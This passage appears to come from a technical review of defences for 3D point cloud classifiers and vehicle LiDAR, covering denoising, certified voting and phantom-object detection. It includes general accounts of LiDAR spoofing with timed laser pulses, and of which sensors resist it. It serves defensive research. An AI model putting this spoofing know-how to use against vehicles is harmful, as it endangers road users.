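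They also tested IF-Defense against stronger attacks than its inventors had mostly used. These attacks make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label while keeping changes to the cloud within a fixed limit, rather than looking for the smallest change that works. Under one such attack, which could shift each coordinate by up to 0.05, the version of IF-Defense that had performed better in the original paper gave accuracies from 45.3% to 73.2% across the six classifiers. PointDP's accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher on average over the attacks they compared.

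PointDP assumes that the encoder's summary still describes the right object, although that summary is computed from the attacked cloud. It also assumes that one amount of noise suits all attacks. Too much noise erases fine detail, which probably explains much of the average accuracy loss of 4.9 percentage points on clean clouds. All the experiments used ModelNet40, so they do not show whether the denoiser can handle the gaps in real scans.

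A later diffusion method, Ada3Diff, sets the amount of noise according to how distorted it estimates each cloud to be. *PWAVEP* reimplemented it, because no official code was available, and found its results unstable. On DGCNN, Ada3Diff beat all the other defences against some attacks. On PointNet, it reached only 51.1% against an attack that preserves the object's shape, where SOR reached 63.1%. *PWAVEP* suggests that the distortion estimate fails for inconspicuous attacks, though the reimplementation may also have played a part.

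### Smoothing with wavelets

The wavelet method in *PWAVEP* needs no training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the x, y and z coordinates as three signals on the resulting graph. A signal's frequency is low if it changes slowly across the object and high if it jumps from neighbour to neighbour. Wavelets split the signals by both frequency and location, so the method can smooth one spot without blurring the rest.

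The method then gives each point a risk score with two parts. One part measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on the high-frequency signal at that point. The other is the squared difference between the point's average neighbour distance and the average over the whole cloud, so both isolated and unusually crowded points score highly. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the method deletes the 10 or so with the highest scores. For the 92 with the next-highest scores, it sets the most influential high-frequency component to zero and rebuilds the coordinates.

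The method assumes that attackers hide their changes at high frequencies. The argument is that a change of fixed strength is less conspicuous at higher frequencies when measured by the earth mover's distance. This distance is how far points would have to travel to turn one cloud into the other. An experiment with ten frequency bands confirmed that the Chamfer distance, the other measure used, stays almost constant as the frequency rises. An attacker who limits only the Chamfer distance, as in one of the standard attacks with added points, therefore has no reason to prefer high frequencies. The derivation also pairs every attacked point with an original one, so it doesn't cover added points.

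The method in *PWAVEP* still worked against added points, with 91.1% accuracy on PointNet and 87.3% on DGCNN. Its score based on neighbour distances may have helped. An attack called AOF, which deliberately changes the low frequencies, is a greater concern. Jamali and colleagues found that untargeted AOF attacks cut PointNet's accuracy to 17.2% with SOR as the defence and 72.7% with IF-Defense. *PWAVEP* did not test AOF, and it used only computer-modelled shapes. On real scans, sensor noise would add high frequencies unrelated to any attack.

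Like risk-optimised removal, the method needs the classifier's gradients. Replacing them with estimates from repeated queries lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and by up to 19 on PointNet++.

### Predicting a correction for every point

Adversarial Point Counterattack (APC), which Jung and colleagues published in April 2026, learns the repair directly from examples of attacked clouds. Its input is a list of coordinates that has already passed through SOR. APC then works as follows:

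1. For each point, a small network reads its coordinates and those of its nearest neighbours, and summarises the local shape.
2. Max pooling over all these local summaries gives one summary of the whole object.
3. A second network combines the local and global summaries for each point.
4. A decoder turns the result into a correction, which is a shift along x, y and z.
5. APC adds each correction to its point and passes the cloud to the classifier.

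These steps do not change the number of points, so APC can fill a hole only by moving existing points into it. APC also keeps any injected point that SOR did not remove, but that point does little damage if the correction moves it onto the surface.

Jung and colleagues attacked clean clouds and trained APC on the resulting pairs of clean and attacked versions. The classifier stays fixed while APC learns to reduce the sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second, the geometric consistency loss, is the average squared distance from each repaired point to the nearest point of the clean cloud. The third, the semantic consistency loss, compares the classifier's features for the repaired cloud with those for the clean one.

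The geometric loss, as defined in the paper, penalises repaired points that lie off the original shape but doesn't penalise missing parts. A repaired airplane with no nose can have a geometric loss of zero if all its points lie on the rest of the airplane. Only the semantic and classification losses can train APC to fill the gap. This fits the ablation on PointNet, where average adversarial accuracy was 83.6% with neither consistency loss, 84.0% with the geometric one, 84.6% with the semantic one and 84.7% with both. The two consistency losses together add only about one percentage point, so most of APC's performance comes from training on attacked clouds with the classification loss.

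The choice of training attacks matters more. When APC trained on a single attack, its average accuracy was 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. Jung and colleagues therefore trained it on a mix of three types, an approach borrowed from hybrid adversarial training of classifiers. On ModelNet40 these were the kNN attack, HiT (which hides the points it shifts in geometrically complex areas) and point deletion. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy on PointNet rose from 75.5% with one attack to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three.

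APC relies on future attacks resembling those it was trained on closely enough for the same corrections to work. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier repair methods, including DUP-Net and PointDP, for generalising poorly to unfamiliar attacks. APC usually does better than this criticism suggests, but not against AdvPC, a shifting attack that uses a shape-reconstruction network to make its changes carry over to other classifiers. DGCNN with APC classified only 63.9% of scanned objects correctly under AdvPC, compared with at least 76.2% under each of the other attacks.

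A trained APC module can also protect a classifier it wasn't trained with. A module trained with PointNet averaged 83.1% on PointNet++ and 81.5% on DGCNN. Modules trained with PointNet++ and DGCNN each averaged only 77.2% on PointNet. This is 7.5 points below the module trained for PointNet and below IF-Defense's 80.6%, so the paper's claim that APC consistently beats the other defences after transfer is wrong. PointNet may be harder to protect because a single misplaced point can change one of its maxima, whereas the other two networks first summarise small neighbourhoods.

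### How much of the gain comes from SOR

DUP-Net, IF-Defense and APC all start with SOR, so their accuracy includes the effect of SOR. Ablations of DUP-Net and IF-Defense separate the effects of the steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ModelNet40, as reported by Zhou and colleagues for DUP-Net and by Wu and colleagues for IF-Defense. The added points come from the attack that limits them by Chamfer distance.

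| Method and classifier | Attack | No defence | SOR only | Repair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUP-Net, PointNet | Added points | 11.8 | 59.1 | 18.0 | 61.4 |
| | Shifted points | 0.7 | 81.4 | 23.9 | 84.5 |
| | 200 points deleted | 39.1 | 36.8 | 48.1 | 43.7 |
| IF-Defense, PointNet | Added points | 0.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 86.8 |
| | Shifted points | 0.0 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| | 200 points deleted | 40.2 | 42.6 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
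| IF-Defense, DGCNN | Added points | 1.5 | 72.5 | 48.6 | 84.2 |
| | Shifted points | 0.0 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| | 200 points deleted | 55.1 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 73.2 |

SOR provides most of the protection against added points. It supplies 47 of the 50 percentage points that DUP-Net gains, and SOR alone beats repair alone in all three comparisons. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that IF-Defense succeeds mainly because of the implicit function holds only for the other attacks. Repair works better without SOR when the attack deletes points.

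Even the gain from repair in IF-Defense may come partly from how the classifiers were trained. Repaired clouds differ slightly from originals, and classifiers trained only on originals lost up to 5% accuracy on clean clouds after the repair. Wu and colleagues therefore evaluated IF-Defense with classifiers trained on both original and repaired clouds. An existing classifier used with the method will probably be somewhat less accurate than the table shows.

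The ablations of APC vary its losses and training data but never remove SOR, so the best available way to judge its learned corrections is to compare APC with SOR alone. On PointNet, SOR reached 85.4% accuracy against ordinary shifted points, and APC added 1.2 percentage points. The gains were larger against HiT (from 16.7% to 85.9%) and deletion (from 38.6% to 79.4%). Against added clusters, APC's lead over SOR was at most 2 points on any of the three classifiers. The learned corrections therefore help mainly against attacks that leave no outliers or that remove points.

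Smoothing can help without any deletion. *PWAVEP* also tests a simple filter that discards all high frequencies and keeps every point. On ModelNet40, this filter beat SOR in 19 of 20 combinations of classifier and attack, all with shifted points. In tests of different settings for the wavelet method, deleting many more than 1% of the points lowered accuracy and distorted the shape more.

### Average accuracy and running time

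Jung and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these repairs under the same conditions, using 11 attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN. The table gives average adversarial accuracy in per cent for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, in that order, and the time to repair one cloud.

| Defence | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN | Time per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 65.8 / 75.1 / 69.6 | 69.4 / 79.1 / 77.5 | not reported |
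| DUP-Net | 72.3 / 77.4 / 42.2 | 71.6 / 80.2 / 71.6 | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | 80.6 / 82.3 / 81.4 | 42.2 / 46.0 / 50.6 | 3.2 s |
| APC | 84.7 / 84.9 / 83.4 | 76.1 / 82.9 / 81.9 | 0.002 s |

APC has the highest average in every column, but each average includes three attacks it trained on. Without those three, its lead over IF-Defense on ModelNet40 shrinks from 4.1 to 2.3 percentage points, from 2.6 to 1.7, and from 2.0 to 0.6. Its lead is much larger on scanned objects, mainly because APC trained on scans and so could learn what their gaps and noise look like.

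APC's speed is its clearer advantage over IF-Defense on computer models. IF-Defense runs an optimisation for every cloud, whereas APC makes one pass through a network with 0.2 million parameters, about 7% of PointNet's size. If APC's time of 0.002 seconds covers only this pass, adding SOR roughly doubles the total, since Wu and colleagues timed SOR at 0.0019 seconds.

Other timings of the older methods differ widely. Wu and colleagues report 0.38 seconds for DUP-Net and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for IF-Defense, while Jamali and colleagues report 0.008 and 0.031 seconds. Processing many clouds at once could explain part of the gap. But Jamali and colleagues also report 0.040 seconds for SOR, which is longer than their time for either method. Since both methods include SOR as a step, their repair times probably leave it out. Anyone choosing a defence for a moving vehicle would need to time the full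 sequence, including SOR, one cloud at a time on the vehicle's own hardware.

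## Voting over parts of the cloud to obtain a guarantee

Filters and repairs have done well against the attacks tried so far, but a better attack may defeat them. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) cites one that often succeeds against DUP-Net. *PointGuard* proposes a mathematically proven defence that classifies many small parts of the cloud separately and outputs the majority label. If each injected point can affect only a few of the parts, a handful of injected points cannot overturn a large majority, wherever the attacker puts them.

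Such defences are measured by certified accuracy, the share of test clouds that the defence classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly if an attacker altered up to a stated number of points. This is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. Accuracy measured against a particular attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could reduce it, so comparing the two figures directly favours the defence without a proof.

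### Random samples

PointGuard draws k points at random from the cloud, classifies this small sample, and repeats the process 10,000 times. It then outputs the most common label. The default k is 16, so most samples contain no injected points at all. If an attacker adds r points to a cloud of n real ones, the share of samples without any injected point is

C(n, k) / C(n + r, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. With 2,048 real points, 30 added ones and k = 16, the share is 79%. If nearly all samples of the clean cloud produced the right label, that label keeps its majority even if the other 21% of samples all produce the same wrong one. The guarantee runs out at about 90 added points, when half the samples contain at least one.

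More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of samples that vote for the winner and the runner-up on the clean cloud. The label provably holds if

C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 < p₁ − p₂

For the 30 added points above, the left side is 0.26, so a lead of 27 percentage points is enough.

Classifying every possible sample is infeasible, so PointGuard estimates p₁ and p₂ from the 10,000 it draws and uses cautious limits for both. With the default settings, these limits are wrong for at most one cloud in 10,000, and a wrong limit does harm only if an attack on that cloud also succeeds. The amount of computation is probably the greater obstacle. According to Jung and colleagues, defences that average over many altered copies need 100 to 10,000 passes through the network, plus extra training of the classifier.

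On ModelNet40, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% with 30 arbitrarily modified points. An actual attack of that size cut the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%. Against deletion attacks, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4% with 50 points missing and 53.5% with 150 missing. DUP-Net's measured accuracy under one such attack was 76.1% and 57.7%, so PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy was only 3 or 4 percentage points lower.

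With a smaller k, each sample is less likely to contain an injected point, but the classifier has fewer points from which to recognise the object. Certified accuracy then starts lower but falls more slowly as the number of altered points grows.

### Disjoint parts

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the chance of error by dividing the cloud without any randomness:

1. Write the coordinates of each point as text and pass the text through a hash function, here MD5. It turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
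2. Divide the number by m, the chosen number of parts. The remainder determines which part the point joins.
3. Classify every part that contains at least one point.
4. Output the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The part a point belongs to depends only on that point's coordinates, so an added point joins one part and leaves the others unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried holding the random draws in PointGuard fixed, but this gave low certified accuracy because, in the worst case, a single added point can affect every sample.

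The proof is short. Suppose the winner has A votes and the runner-up has B. An added point can change at most one vote, and the worst change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After t added points, the lead is still at least A − B − 2t. The label therefore holds, ties aside, as long as

t ≤ (A − B) / 2

The same limit applies to deleted points. A modified point can move from one part to another. This can change two votes and shorten the lead by four, so the limit for modified points is (A − B) / 4.

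If a cloud is divided into 400 parts, with 300 votes for "chair", 60 for "toilet" and 40 for other labels, "chair" leads by 240 votes. The label then stays the same after up to 120 added points or 60 modified ones. Changes at either limit could produce a tie, so the limits drop to 119 and 59 if "toilet" comes before "chair" in the list.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the hash function and adjusts the last digit of a coordinate until the point lands in a chosen part. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every added point lands in a different part and reverses its vote. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no larger limit holds for all classifiers, by constructing a classifier that fails with one more point. A real network may ignore many injected points, so the label of a particular cloud can survive more of them than the limit.

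At run time, a user has only the cloud that arrived, which may already contain injected points. The limit still helps, because it applies to removing points as well as adding them. If the winning label leads by 240 votes, removing any 120 or so points would not change it, so the original cloud had the same label provided the attacker added no more than that. If the lead is narrow, even a small attack could have decided the result. Even with a wide lead, the original cloud's label may have been wrong.

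### What the certified results compare

Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40 with 10,000 points per object, about ten times as many as most of the studies above used. With each cloud divided into 400 parts, certified accuracy was 79% when an attacker could add, delete or modify any 50 points. PointGuard and an older method, randomised smoothing, both had 0%. An undefended PointNet lost much of its accuracy after an attacker added or modified a single point, which fits the way max pooling lets one extreme point determine a channel.

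By the formula above, withstanding 50 modified points requires a lead of about 200 votes, so the correct label must have led by at least that much on 79% of the test objects. If the attacker can only add points, the same objects withstand 100 added points.

PointGuard's result is 0% because Zhang and colleagues used k = 256 to bring its clean accuracy close to PointCert's. With samples that large, half of them contain an injected point once an attacker has added about 27 points to a cloud of 10,000, so no classifier could have obtained a certificate for 50. With k = 16, the ceiling would be above 400 points. PointGuard's guarantee depends almost entirely on the share of points modified, so its 69.7% with 30 modified points out of 2,048 corresponds to roughly the same accuracy with 147 out of 10,000. PointCert with 400 parts can never certify more than 100 modified points. Zhang and colleagues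 confirm that PointGuard tolerates more modified points when k is very small, but its clean accuracy is then much lower than PointCert's. PointCert's advantage is that it provides more protection at the same clean accuracy.

The 0% for randomised smoothing is even less informative. This method, which is common for images, adds random noise to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives the size of the change that it can certify as

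R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares as before, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R limits the total displacement, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.32.

The formula requires a fixed number of coordinates, so it cannot cover added or deleted points. For modified points, Zhang and colleagues had to allow for a point moving between opposite corners of the cube around the object, a distance of 3.46. Certifying one such point would require an R of at least 3.46, or nearly 14σ with their σ of 0.25. Certifying an R of 4σ already takes about 100,000 noisy copies, so the method could not realistically certify a single arbitrarily placed point, though it suits attacks that shift many points slightly.

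The study also attacked the voting defences directly, choosing points to mislead as many parts or samples as possible. PointCert had the highest measured accuracy against added and modified points. PointGuard did better against deletion because each of its samples still contains k points after an attacker deletes thousands, while PointCert's parts shrink.

Zhang and colleagues plot PointCert's clean accuracy but do not state it as a number. It must be at least 79%, since certified accuracy cannot exceed it. They trained the classifiers on only half the usual training set, so the gap between PointCert's clean accuracy and published PointNet results overstates how much accuracy the defence loses. They did not compare PointCert with SOR or any other filter.

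### Choosing the number of parts and retraining

The number of parts, m, determines both the largest possible guarantee and how much of the object each vote can draw on. The table shows this for a cloud of 10,000 points, calculated from the limits above for a unanimous vote:

| Parts | Average points per part | Most added points | Most modified points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
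| 400 | 25 | 200 | 100 |
| 800 | 12.5 | 400 | 200 |

With fewer parts, clean accuracy was higher because each part contained more of the object, but certified accuracy fell to zero sooner. The parts should also be similar in size, since a part with very few points is likely to cast a wrong vote. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MD5 with a simple rule based on the average of a point's coordinates, the parts became less even in size and certified accuracy fell.

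The largest possible guarantee is much smaller for sparse clouds. At 25 points per part, a standard ModelNet40 cloud of 1,024 points has about 40 parts, so the guarantee cannot exceed 20 added points. An object that returns 100 points to a LiDAR sensor would have four parts and a guarantee of at most two added points.

A network trained on whole objects is poor at recognising 25 scattered points. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the training clouds in the same way and trained the classifier on the parts, giving each part the label of its object. This produced the highest certified accuracy, and the 79% comes from a classifier trained this way. Training on samples also improved PointGuard substantially. These results require the labelled training data and a replacement for the existing classifier, whereas a filter such as SOR requires neither.

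For users who cannot retrain the classifier, Zhang and colleagues put a completion network in front of it. The network fills in the rest of the object from one part, and the unchanged classifier labels the completed cloud. They train the network to produce completions that resemble the original and that the classifier labels correctly. Giving too much weight to correct labelling makes the completed shapes unrealistic and lowers certified accuracy. Completion gave better results than passing the bare parts to the unchanged classifier, but worse results than retraining. The guarantee still holds because each completed cloud depends on only one part.

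PointCert took less than 0.51 seconds per cloud with 400 parts. Because each part is small, classifying all 400 takes much less computation than 400 passes over the whole cloud. Half a second is still a long time for a vehicle whose sensor scans the road ten times a second and which has many objects to classify on a busy street.

### The limits of the guarantee

With 400 votes, PointCert can never guarantee a correct label against more than 200 added points, even if every part votes for the right label. The dense laser attacks considered in *ADoPT* (2023) also inject up to 200 points. Using more parts raises this limit, but only for clouds with enough points to fill them.

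The proof also covers only single-object classification. A detector outputs a list of boxes, so a scene has no single label to vote on. Dividing the whole scene by hashing would also thin out every object. In an average Waymo frame of 177,000 points, each of 400 parts would contain about 440 points for the entire street. A pedestrian with 200 points would be missing from more than half of the parts and would rarely have more than a few points in any of the rest.

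Voting on each detected box separately doesn't solve the problem either. A phantom car on an empty road consists almost entirely of injected points, so nearly every part of it could produce a vote for "car". The guarantee protects the label of a real object against a limited number of fake points, but it doesn't establish that the object exists.

### Certified defences since PointGuard

Both methods handle a cluster of injected points poorly, because the points end up in many different parts or samples. If an attacker places 200 points close together without regard to the hash, they fall into about 158 of PointCert's 400 parts. *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, by Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and votes over random sets of them. A compact cluster then affects only a few voxels, however many points it contains.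 When an attack added a ball of up to 500 points to ModelNet40 objects, measured accuracy levelled off at 75% with this method and 45% with PointGuard. The paper reports no certified accuracy, and its proof counts only voxels that already contain points, so it doesn't cover a cluster in empty space beside the object.

Most later work certifies against other kinds of change. *TPC* (2022) covers transformations of the whole cloud, such as rotations. It also reports a certified ratio, the share of clouds whose label provably stays the same. This differs from certified accuracy because it counts clouds whether or not their label is correct. *COMMIT* (2024) extends certification to systems that combine several sensors, but against semantic attacks, such as turning or moving a whole object, rather than injected points. *AGNNCert* (2025) applies hashing and voting to graphs, as Zhang and colleagues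 had suggested.

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, which aims to certify predictions against small shifts in the points but not against added points. It groups points by the frequency that dominates at each one, as in the wavelet method above, and takes a vote over 32 overlapping groups of 128 points. On ModelNet40, the paper reports some certified accuracy up to a total L2 displacement of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomised smoothing. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, 0.12 means moving each point by less than 0.004.

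The paper's proof does not establish even this much. It is meant to show that small shifts leave every point in the same groups, and that the votes therefore stay the same. But the classifier also takes the shifted coordinates as input, so its votes could change even if the groups did not. One step also requires 2x + x² to be smaller than x/2 for small positive x, which is never true. The certified figures are therefore unreliable, though the measured ones do not depend on the proof. Under a strong shifting attack on PointNet, accuracy was 78.9% with FreqCert, 74.8% with DUP-Net and 74.1% with IF-Defense.

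No defence from 2024 to 2026 appears to have improved on PointCert's guarantee against added points. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (July 2026) still names PointGuard as its example of a certified defence.

Some newer methods keep the averaging but offer only measured accuracy, not a guarantee. *CausalPC* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) raised DGCNN's accuracy under attack on ModelNet40 from 29.2% to 72.0%, while the best competing defence reached 42.4%. In later tests by Jung and colleagues, it averaged 74.8% on PointNet and 77.0% on DGCNN over 11 attacks, below IF-Defense on both. Against injected points, it had little or no advantage over SOR. On PointNet, CausalPC was 3.5 percentage points ahead against single added points and level with SOR against clusters. On DGCNN, SOR was ahead by 2.8 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. SOR also needs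 only one pass through the classifier.

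## Rejecting phantom objects in vehicle LiDAR scans

Unlike the single-object defences described so far, a defence against phantom objects in driving scans has to determine whether an object exists. Most of the evidence comes from outside the object, such as from the space behind it, earlier scans or the camera image.

### How a laser adds points to a scan

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual spoofing equipment. A photodiode picks up the LiDAR's pulses, so the attacker knows where the sensor is in its scanning pattern and can predict when it will fire in a chosen direction. A laser then sends a pulse timed to arrive when a real echo would. Delaying this pulse by 100 nanoseconds moves the fake point 15 metres further away. The sensor takes the point's direction from its own scanning pattern, so the attacker can only move the point along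 the line of sight. A sensor normally records one point per pulse, so the fake point also replaces the real one in that direction.

If the attacker relayed each pulse on receiving it, the phantom could never appear closer than the spoofing device. Predicting the pulses lets the attacker fire early and make the phantom appear closer.

According to Sato and colleagues, spoofers could inject about 10 points in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. PLA-LiDAR, an attack from 2023, reached 4,200. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 into a VLP-16, an older sensor with 16 laser beams, by using a better-focused and more precisely timed laser. The fake points landed within about 10 cm of the intended range, though the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm from one scan to the next.

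A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. An attacker who could inject only 200 points had to rely on the detector mistaking a sparse shape for a distant or half-hidden car. With 6,000 points, the attacker can reproduce the whole car, and several software defences are built on the assumption that this is impossible.

The attack is still awkward to carry out. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, estimate that the PLA-LiDAR equipment weighs at least 3 kg on the roof of the attacker's car and 17 kg inside it. The road trials took place at about 5 km/h, with the cars 5 to 15 metres apart. Sato and colleagues did not test their spoofer on moving vehicles but expect it would work.

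### Sensors that are harder to spoof

Newer sensors have features that stop them from interfering with each other, and these also hinder spoofing. Some vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come. The Hesai XT32 appears to use a fingerprint instead. It sends two pulses for each measurement and probably accepts an echo only if its two pulses are separated by the same gap.

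Sato and colleagues fired a laser at seven sensors and counted the injected points. They synchronised the laser with the two older Velodyne sensors and fired it rapidly without synchronisation at the other five.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | Points injected |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 |
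| RoboSense Helios | random timing | 3,203 |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprint | 113 |

The number of injected points is a poor measure of an attack's danger. The 19,182 points on the Horizon lay at random distances and formed no shape. The attacker could draw a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, every fake pulse produced two points at the same distance. The count on the OS1-32 was low mainly because the sensor uses an unusual wavelength, for which the team had no suitable laser.

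To test how detectors respond to such points, the team simulated a phantom car 0 to 14 metres ahead and added the errors measured for each sensor. An attack succeeded if any reported box overlapped the intended position. Without random timing, attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against five detectors trained on KITTI, a widely used set of driving scans. With random timing, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%.

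The benefit depended heavily on the training data. PointPillars, a fast detector used in the open-source driving software Apollo, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 16% when trained on Waymo scans, 90% when trained on Lyft scans and 100% when trained on nuScenes scans. The Lyft and nuScenes versions reported a car from as few as 10 points, which makes them easy to fool with injected points but good at finding real cars that are mostly hidden. In the same study, they resisted deletion attacks better than the Waymo and Apollo versions.

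Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible, but their results for PointPillars trained on KITTI do not support this. The attack succeeded 2% of the time with the weakest randomisation, where errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and 60% of the time with the strongest, where errors reached 191 metres. Very large errors empty the space where the phantom should be, and a later attack with mirrors showed that detectors trained on KITTI sometimes report cars in empty patches.

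The XT32's fingerprint gave little protection against phantoms, because about 100 fake points still got through by chance, and in the simulation a phantom with 100 points was only 3% less successful on average than a complete one. The fingerprint worked much better against deletion attacks. When a simulated attack began to hide a stopped car 18 metres or more ahead, the vehicle crashed in all ten trials with each of three other sensors and in none with the XT32.

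Random timing does not shorten the sensor's range, but a more complex fingerprint does, because it needs more pulses per measurement and eye-safety rules limit their total power. With N pulses, the range shrinks to roughly 1/√N of its former value, so four pulses would halve it. Software checks can protect even vehicles whose sensors have neither feature.

### Why single-object filters suit scenes poorly

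SOR would leave a phantom car made of 2,000 points intact, because none of its points are isolated, but it would thin out a distant real car. The isolated points in a driving scan mostly belong to real objects far away, because the laser beams spread apart with distance. The 16 beams of a VLP-16 cover 30 degrees, so they are 2 degrees apart. The gap between neighbouring beams is 35 cm at 10 metres and 1.4 metres at 40 metres, where only one or two rows of points land on a car. In simulations by Capraru and colleagues, a real car returned 96 to 183 points to this sensor at 10 to 15 metres, but only 37 to 46 at 20 to 24 metres.

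*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds 5 to 40 points close to a real object to hide it or change its label. On KITTI, 10 points fooled PointPillars about 82% of the time for clearly visible cars. Randomly deleting up to 2,000 points, or 1.7% of the scan, as a defence barely lowered the attack's success.

The test deleted only 1.7% of all points, whereas SRS usually drops half of a cloud. At that rate, ten injected points all survive about 84% of the time, so the result shows only that a light version fails, as expected. A version strong enough to disrupt the attack would also remove half of the points on every distant pedestrian.

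### Free space and shadows

CARLO, a defence from 2020, uses the fact that laser light cannot pass through a solid car. For each box the detector reports, it examines the frustum, the wedge of space that spreads out from the sensor through the box. It counts the points behind the box and divides that count by the total number of points in the frustum. If a fake car has 60 points where a real one would return 2,000, most of the laser pulses pass through the box and strike the road or a wall behind it. The ratio is then high, and CARLO rejects the box.

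A phantom as dense as a real car defeats this rule, because each fake point replaces the real return in its direction, leaving few points behind the phantom. Sato and colleagues therefore conclude that their spoofer invalidates CARLO's main assumption, but only on the VLP-16. On sensors with random timing, many fake points should land behind the box, which ought to make CARLO more effective.

CARLO also did badly against sparse phantoms when *ADoPT* retested it on nuScenes scans with PointPillars. It flagged 54.4% of scans with a sparse phantom car and 47.9% of clean scans, which is little better than chance. Against dense phantoms, it flagged 48% to 49% of attacked scans and 47.2% of clean ones.

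CARLO can have a high false alarm rate even if it misjudges few objects, because one wrongly rejected box is enough to flag a whole scan. If a street scene has 20 boxes and CARLO wrongly rejects 3% of boxes, it will flag 46% of clean scans. Loose boxes add to the false alarms, because points beside a real car can then count as points that passed through it.

Shadow-Catcher, a related defence, relies on the fact that a solid object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow without points behind it. It calculates where the shadow of each reported object should fall, scores the shadow's shape and the density of points inside it, and rejects the object if the score is abnormal. A later method by the same group searches for shadows without an object, which may reveal a real car that an attacker has hidden. Both methods need enough points on the surrounding ground for a shadow to stand out, and Shadow-Catcher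 shares CARLO's weakness against complete phantoms.

### Consistency over time

Real objects move continuously, whereas a phantom can appear from nowhere. An earlier defence, 3D-TC2, predicts where objects will move and compares the prediction with the detector's boxes. *ADoPT* works directly on the points, so errors by the detector cannot mislead it:

1. It takes the last ten scans and estimates how every point has moved from one scan to the next.
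2. It uses these movements to shift the old points to where they should be now, and merges them into one dense cloud.
3. It adds the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters.
4. It discards every cluster that contains at least one old point, because something was already there.
5. If enough remains, it flags the scan as attacked.

A phantom disturbs the first step, in which the method computes movements that bring the old scan as close as possible to the new one. These movements tend to pull points from nearby real objects towards the phantom. *ADoPT* counters this by penalising neighbouring points that move in different directions.

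The tests injected two kinds of phantom object into nuScenes scans. Dense phantoms had up to 200 points and fooled the detector in 96% to 97% of cases, while sparse phantoms had up to 64 points and fooled it in less than 21%. The table gives the percentage of scans flagged, with the detector that supplied the boxes in brackets.

| Scans | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 (PointPillars) | 3D-TC2 (SECOND) |
|---|---|---|---|
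| Dense phantom car | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Dense phantom cyclist | 98.3 | 95.0 | 45.8 |
| Dense phantom pedestrian | 95.2 | 56.9 | 47.5 |
| Clean, in the test of dense phantoms | 4.5 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| Sparse phantom car | 85.4 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Clean, in the test of sparse phantoms | 9.3 | 16.6 | 16.3 |

*ADoPT* has a clear advantage for small objects, which detectors often miss or enclose in badly fitting boxes. Assuming that flagging a scan always stops the attack, the attack success rate (ASR) of dense phantoms would fall from about 96% to below 5%. The effect on sparse phantoms is harder to judge because most of them failed to fool the detector even without the defence.

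The false alarm rates are per scan, so at ten scans a second, 9.3% means almost one false alarm every second and 4.5% means about one every two seconds. A car could not drive if it braked at each one. Waiting for three alarms in a row would cut the 9.3% rate to about one false alarm every two minutes if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a real car that emerges from behind a lorry may look new in several consecutive scans.

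Even these rates depend on the defender knowing which attack to expect. In a supplement, lead author Cho explains that the team chose the clustering settings separately for each attack, picking those that came closest to perfect detection without false alarms. For dense phantoms, a cluster needed at least 17 points with a distance threshold of 0.25; for sparse ones, it needed at least 9 points with a threshold of 0.75. A vehicle would have to run both settings, with a combined false alarm rate between 9.3% and 13.8%, or accept weaker protection against one of the attacks.

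The tests also covered only phantoms that appear in a single scan. For longer attacks, *ADoPT* suggests deleting the fake points as soon as it detects them, so that they never enter the history. But if it misses a phantom once, the fake points stay in the history and can make the phantom look familiar in the next scan. If errors are independent, a detection rate of 85.4% gives a 79% chance of at least one miss in ten scans. For dense cars, the chance is still about 25%.

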